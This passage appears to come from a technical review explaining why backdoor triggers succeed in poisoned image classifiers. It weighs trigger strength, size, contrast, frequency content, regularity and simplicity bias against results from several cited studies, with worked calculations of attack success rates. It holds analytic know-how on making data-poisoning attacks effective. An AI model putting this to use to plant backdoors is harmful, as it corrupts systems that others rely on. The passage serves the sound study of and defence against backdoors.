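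Suppose that few training points carry the trigger but that it is strong enough for the model to fit them. The trigger then contributes whatever is missing between −1 and the score that the rest of the image earns. The following values are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper:

| Altered training images, apart from the trigger | Their score | Trigger's contribution | Success on source-class images |
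|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the target class | −0.69 | −0.31 | 20% |
| No features of either class | 0 | −1 | 75% |
| Typical of the source class | 0.69 | −1.69 | 98% |

The last row also describes the dirty-label case. Turner and colleagues found the same order. The plain patch rarely worked, blurred images helped, and images with features of a wrong class helped most.

The model may also explain why test-time amplification is so effective under correct labels. Tripling the trigger's strength at test time raises success in the first row from 20% to 69% in the linear case. With feature learning, the trigger's contribution grows ninefold, and nearly every attack succeeds.

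The 20% limit doesn't hold for real networks, since the checkerboard succeeded on more than 95% of images when the labels were correct and there was no amplification. Real networks usually train with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding higher confidence after squared error would have stopped, and they have far more features than one neuron.

### Size and contrast

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how the size and visibility of a trigger affect the speed of learning. They minimised

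L(clean images) + b · L(altered images) + regularisation

and raised the weight b from 0 to 1. For each value, they recorded the loss on triggered test images. The faster this loss falls, the more easily the classifier learns the trigger.

Doubling the width of a patch made the loss fall faster on both MNIST (from 3 to 6 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (from 8 to 16). Raising the intensity limit of a whole-image pattern from 10 to 75 had the same effect on Imagenette. Strong regularisation, which keeps a classifier simple, slowed learning.

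These experiments used false labels and mostly linear or kernel classifiers that separated two classes. The measure worked less well on neural networks. Its estimated starting slope was between 0.995 and 1.000, out of a maximum of 1, for every network Cinà and colleagues trained, while the attack's success rate ranged from 42% to 95%.

Trigger strength explains why noise suddenly works above a certain level, and contrast probably explains much of the red patch's lead in the driving game. Neither explains why success rates for Yang and colleagues' patterns ranged from 4% to 96% at the same bound and energy.

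Strength also affects how much the choice of trigger matters. Yu and colleagues compared eight attacks on ResNet18 with 500 altered images. Success ranged from 12% to 33% at a trigger strength of 8/255, from 22% to 93% at 16/255, and from 80% to 99% at 32/255, so the choice of attack mattered most at the middle strength.

### A head start in a clean model

A learned trigger may already push images towards the target class before any poisoning. In the Gaussian model, the success rate without poisoning is

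Φ(−S − αTρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the direction from the target class to the source class, after rescaling by the spread of the data. If the trigger points partly towards the target class, ρ is negative. With S = 1.5, αT = 3 and ρ = −0.5, the trigger works on 50% of source-class images without any poisoning, compared with 7% if ρ = 0.

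Both Luo and colleagues and Lederer and colleagues measured large head starts for learned triggers. But a head start isn't necessary, because the checkerboard succeeded almost without one.

A trigger that already pushes images towards the target class is not necessarily easier to learn. A single pattern that pushes cars towards "bird" will probably also make birds look more like birds, which works against Yu and colleagues' first condition. Luo and colleagues' image-specific perturbations avoid this problem because they push target-class images away from their class in training.

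Learned triggers may also be easier for a network to detect. At 16/255, Yu and colleagues' small network had a loss of 0.002 in telling images with the universal perturbation from clean ones, compared with 0.014 for noise. The noise already changed every pixel by the maximum amount, so the improvement came from optimising the pattern.

### Fine detail and frequency

Photographs contain little fine detail compared with their broad shapes, so a finely detailed trigger should be easy to separate from them. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) split images into waves of different frequencies and found much more high-frequency content, or fine detail, in images with common backdoor triggers. A patch adds sharp edges, and blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

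A detector trained on photographs with random blocks, Gaussian noise, shadows and blends caught 98.5% of images carrying triggers it had not seen in training. Fine detail therefore distinguished images with these triggers from ordinary photographs, but this doesn't prove that the networks relied on that detail.

A trigger can work without fine detail. Zeng and colleagues optimised a smooth trigger by filtering out high frequencies at each step. When they altered and mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time. Random patches and photographs filtered in a similar way averaged 75.54%, so networks also learned unoptimised smooth patterns.

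Part of that 22-point gap may arise because Zeng and colleagues chose as their target the class towards which the smooth pattern already pushed a clean network's predictions. Smooth triggers may also be much less effective when labels are correct, since an earlier attack's smooth trigger did poorly in the *Narcissus* experiments.

Frequency is also a poor predictor of whether noise will work as a trigger. Independent random pixels have equal power at all frequencies, so they contain far more fine detail than a photograph. That detail is not enough to make noise an effective trigger, since Yang and colleagues found that it had almost no effect at 10/255.

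### Regular patterns, shifts and filters

A checkerboard may do better than noise with the same energy because it is regular, so shifts during training barely change it. But Yu and colleagues also trained with random flips or crops, and their noise still reached 99% at 32/255. They used 500 altered images and 150 passes through the data, so altered images were shown to the network 75,000 times. If their crops produced the usual 162 versions of each image, the noise appeared in each version about 460 times, compared with roughly 12 in the example for Yang and colleagues' 20 images.

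Repetition wasn't enough by itself, however. At 16/255, the noise had almost no effect despite the same number of presentations.

Regularity could also help through the network's filters. Suppose a 3-by-3 filter exactly matches a checkerboard of ±10 brightness levels. Its response is +90 or −90 at every position away from the edges. If the network keeps only the positive values, as many networks do, the average response is 45, compared with about 12 for the same filter on random ±10 noise. The noise would have to be almost four times as strong to produce the same average response.

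This is roughly consistent with the results, since noise fails at 16/255 and works at 32/255, while a checkerboard works at 10/255. But the calculation doesn't account for the photograph under the trigger, and the numbers of altered images differ by a factor of 25.

This explanation only partly fits fixed patches. A filter can still detect a patch after the image shifts, but crops and flips made the patch that Turner and colleagues placed in one corner almost useless.

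### Does the network learn the trigger first?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest features that predict the label, such as a texture, before more complex ones. If triggers are simpler than natural features, networks should learn them first.

Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger fits this prediction. It reached about 95% success within one pass through the data, while the network's training accuracy was still below 30%. The filtered patches and photographs took longer. But the false labels also strongly favored learning the trigger early.

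*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by adding a two-layer side branch to a deeper network and averaging the two outputs. During the first few passes through CIFAR-10, the side branch responded more strongly to the triggers than the deeper network did, but classified clean images less accurately. The branch also had an attention module that helps it focus on small regions, so simplicity may not be the only reason it learned the triggers faster.

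Zhu and colleagues also compared the gradients reaching the two branches, both in attacks with false labels and in attacks with correct ones. The ratio of the side branch's gradient to the deeper branch's began near 1. It stayed there on clean images, but on altered images it rose above 20 for a BadNets patch and above 1,000 for some clean-label attacks. The researchers conclude that the side branch takes over learning the trigger.

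For clean-label attacks, the high ratio could instead mean that the deeper branch already recognised the images from their natural features, not that the side branch had learned the trigger. If a branch gives probability p to the correct label, its gradient is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1. A side branch at p = 0.5 and a deeper branch at p = 0.9998 would therefore give a ratio of about 1,250.

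The side branch's lead in learning the triggers was also temporary. When Zhu and colleagues trained both branches without extra loss terms and then removed the side branch, the remaining network still responded to the triggers 91% of the time, on average across five attacks. When they added loss terms that kept the two branches apart, the average was 0.48%.

Early learning is therefore common but perhaps not universal, since the early training loss gave no sign of it for the checkerboard.

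### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that triggers are not fundamentally different from natural features. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so someone inspecting the data would find correctly labelled pictures of cats wearing hats. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat".

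They define a feature's strength as the change in g, the model's average output, when one more training image contains it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if adding one more example of it to the training set noticeably improves accuracy on images that contain it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, while sky and grass are weak ones. To estimate the strength of a small red square added to falsely labeled images, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset and grouped them by the number of altered images in their training data.

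This approach classifies triggers by a single measurement, their strength, rather than as noise, patches or learned patterns. It doesn't predict which trigger will be strong, since measuring strength requires training models with the trigger.

For clean-label attacks, the definition should use the output on triggered images from classes other than the target. Khaddaj and colleagues average the output over images in the dataset that contain the feature. In a clean-label attack, these images already belong to the target class, so a model can classify them correctly without using the trigger, and even a very effective trigger could look weak.
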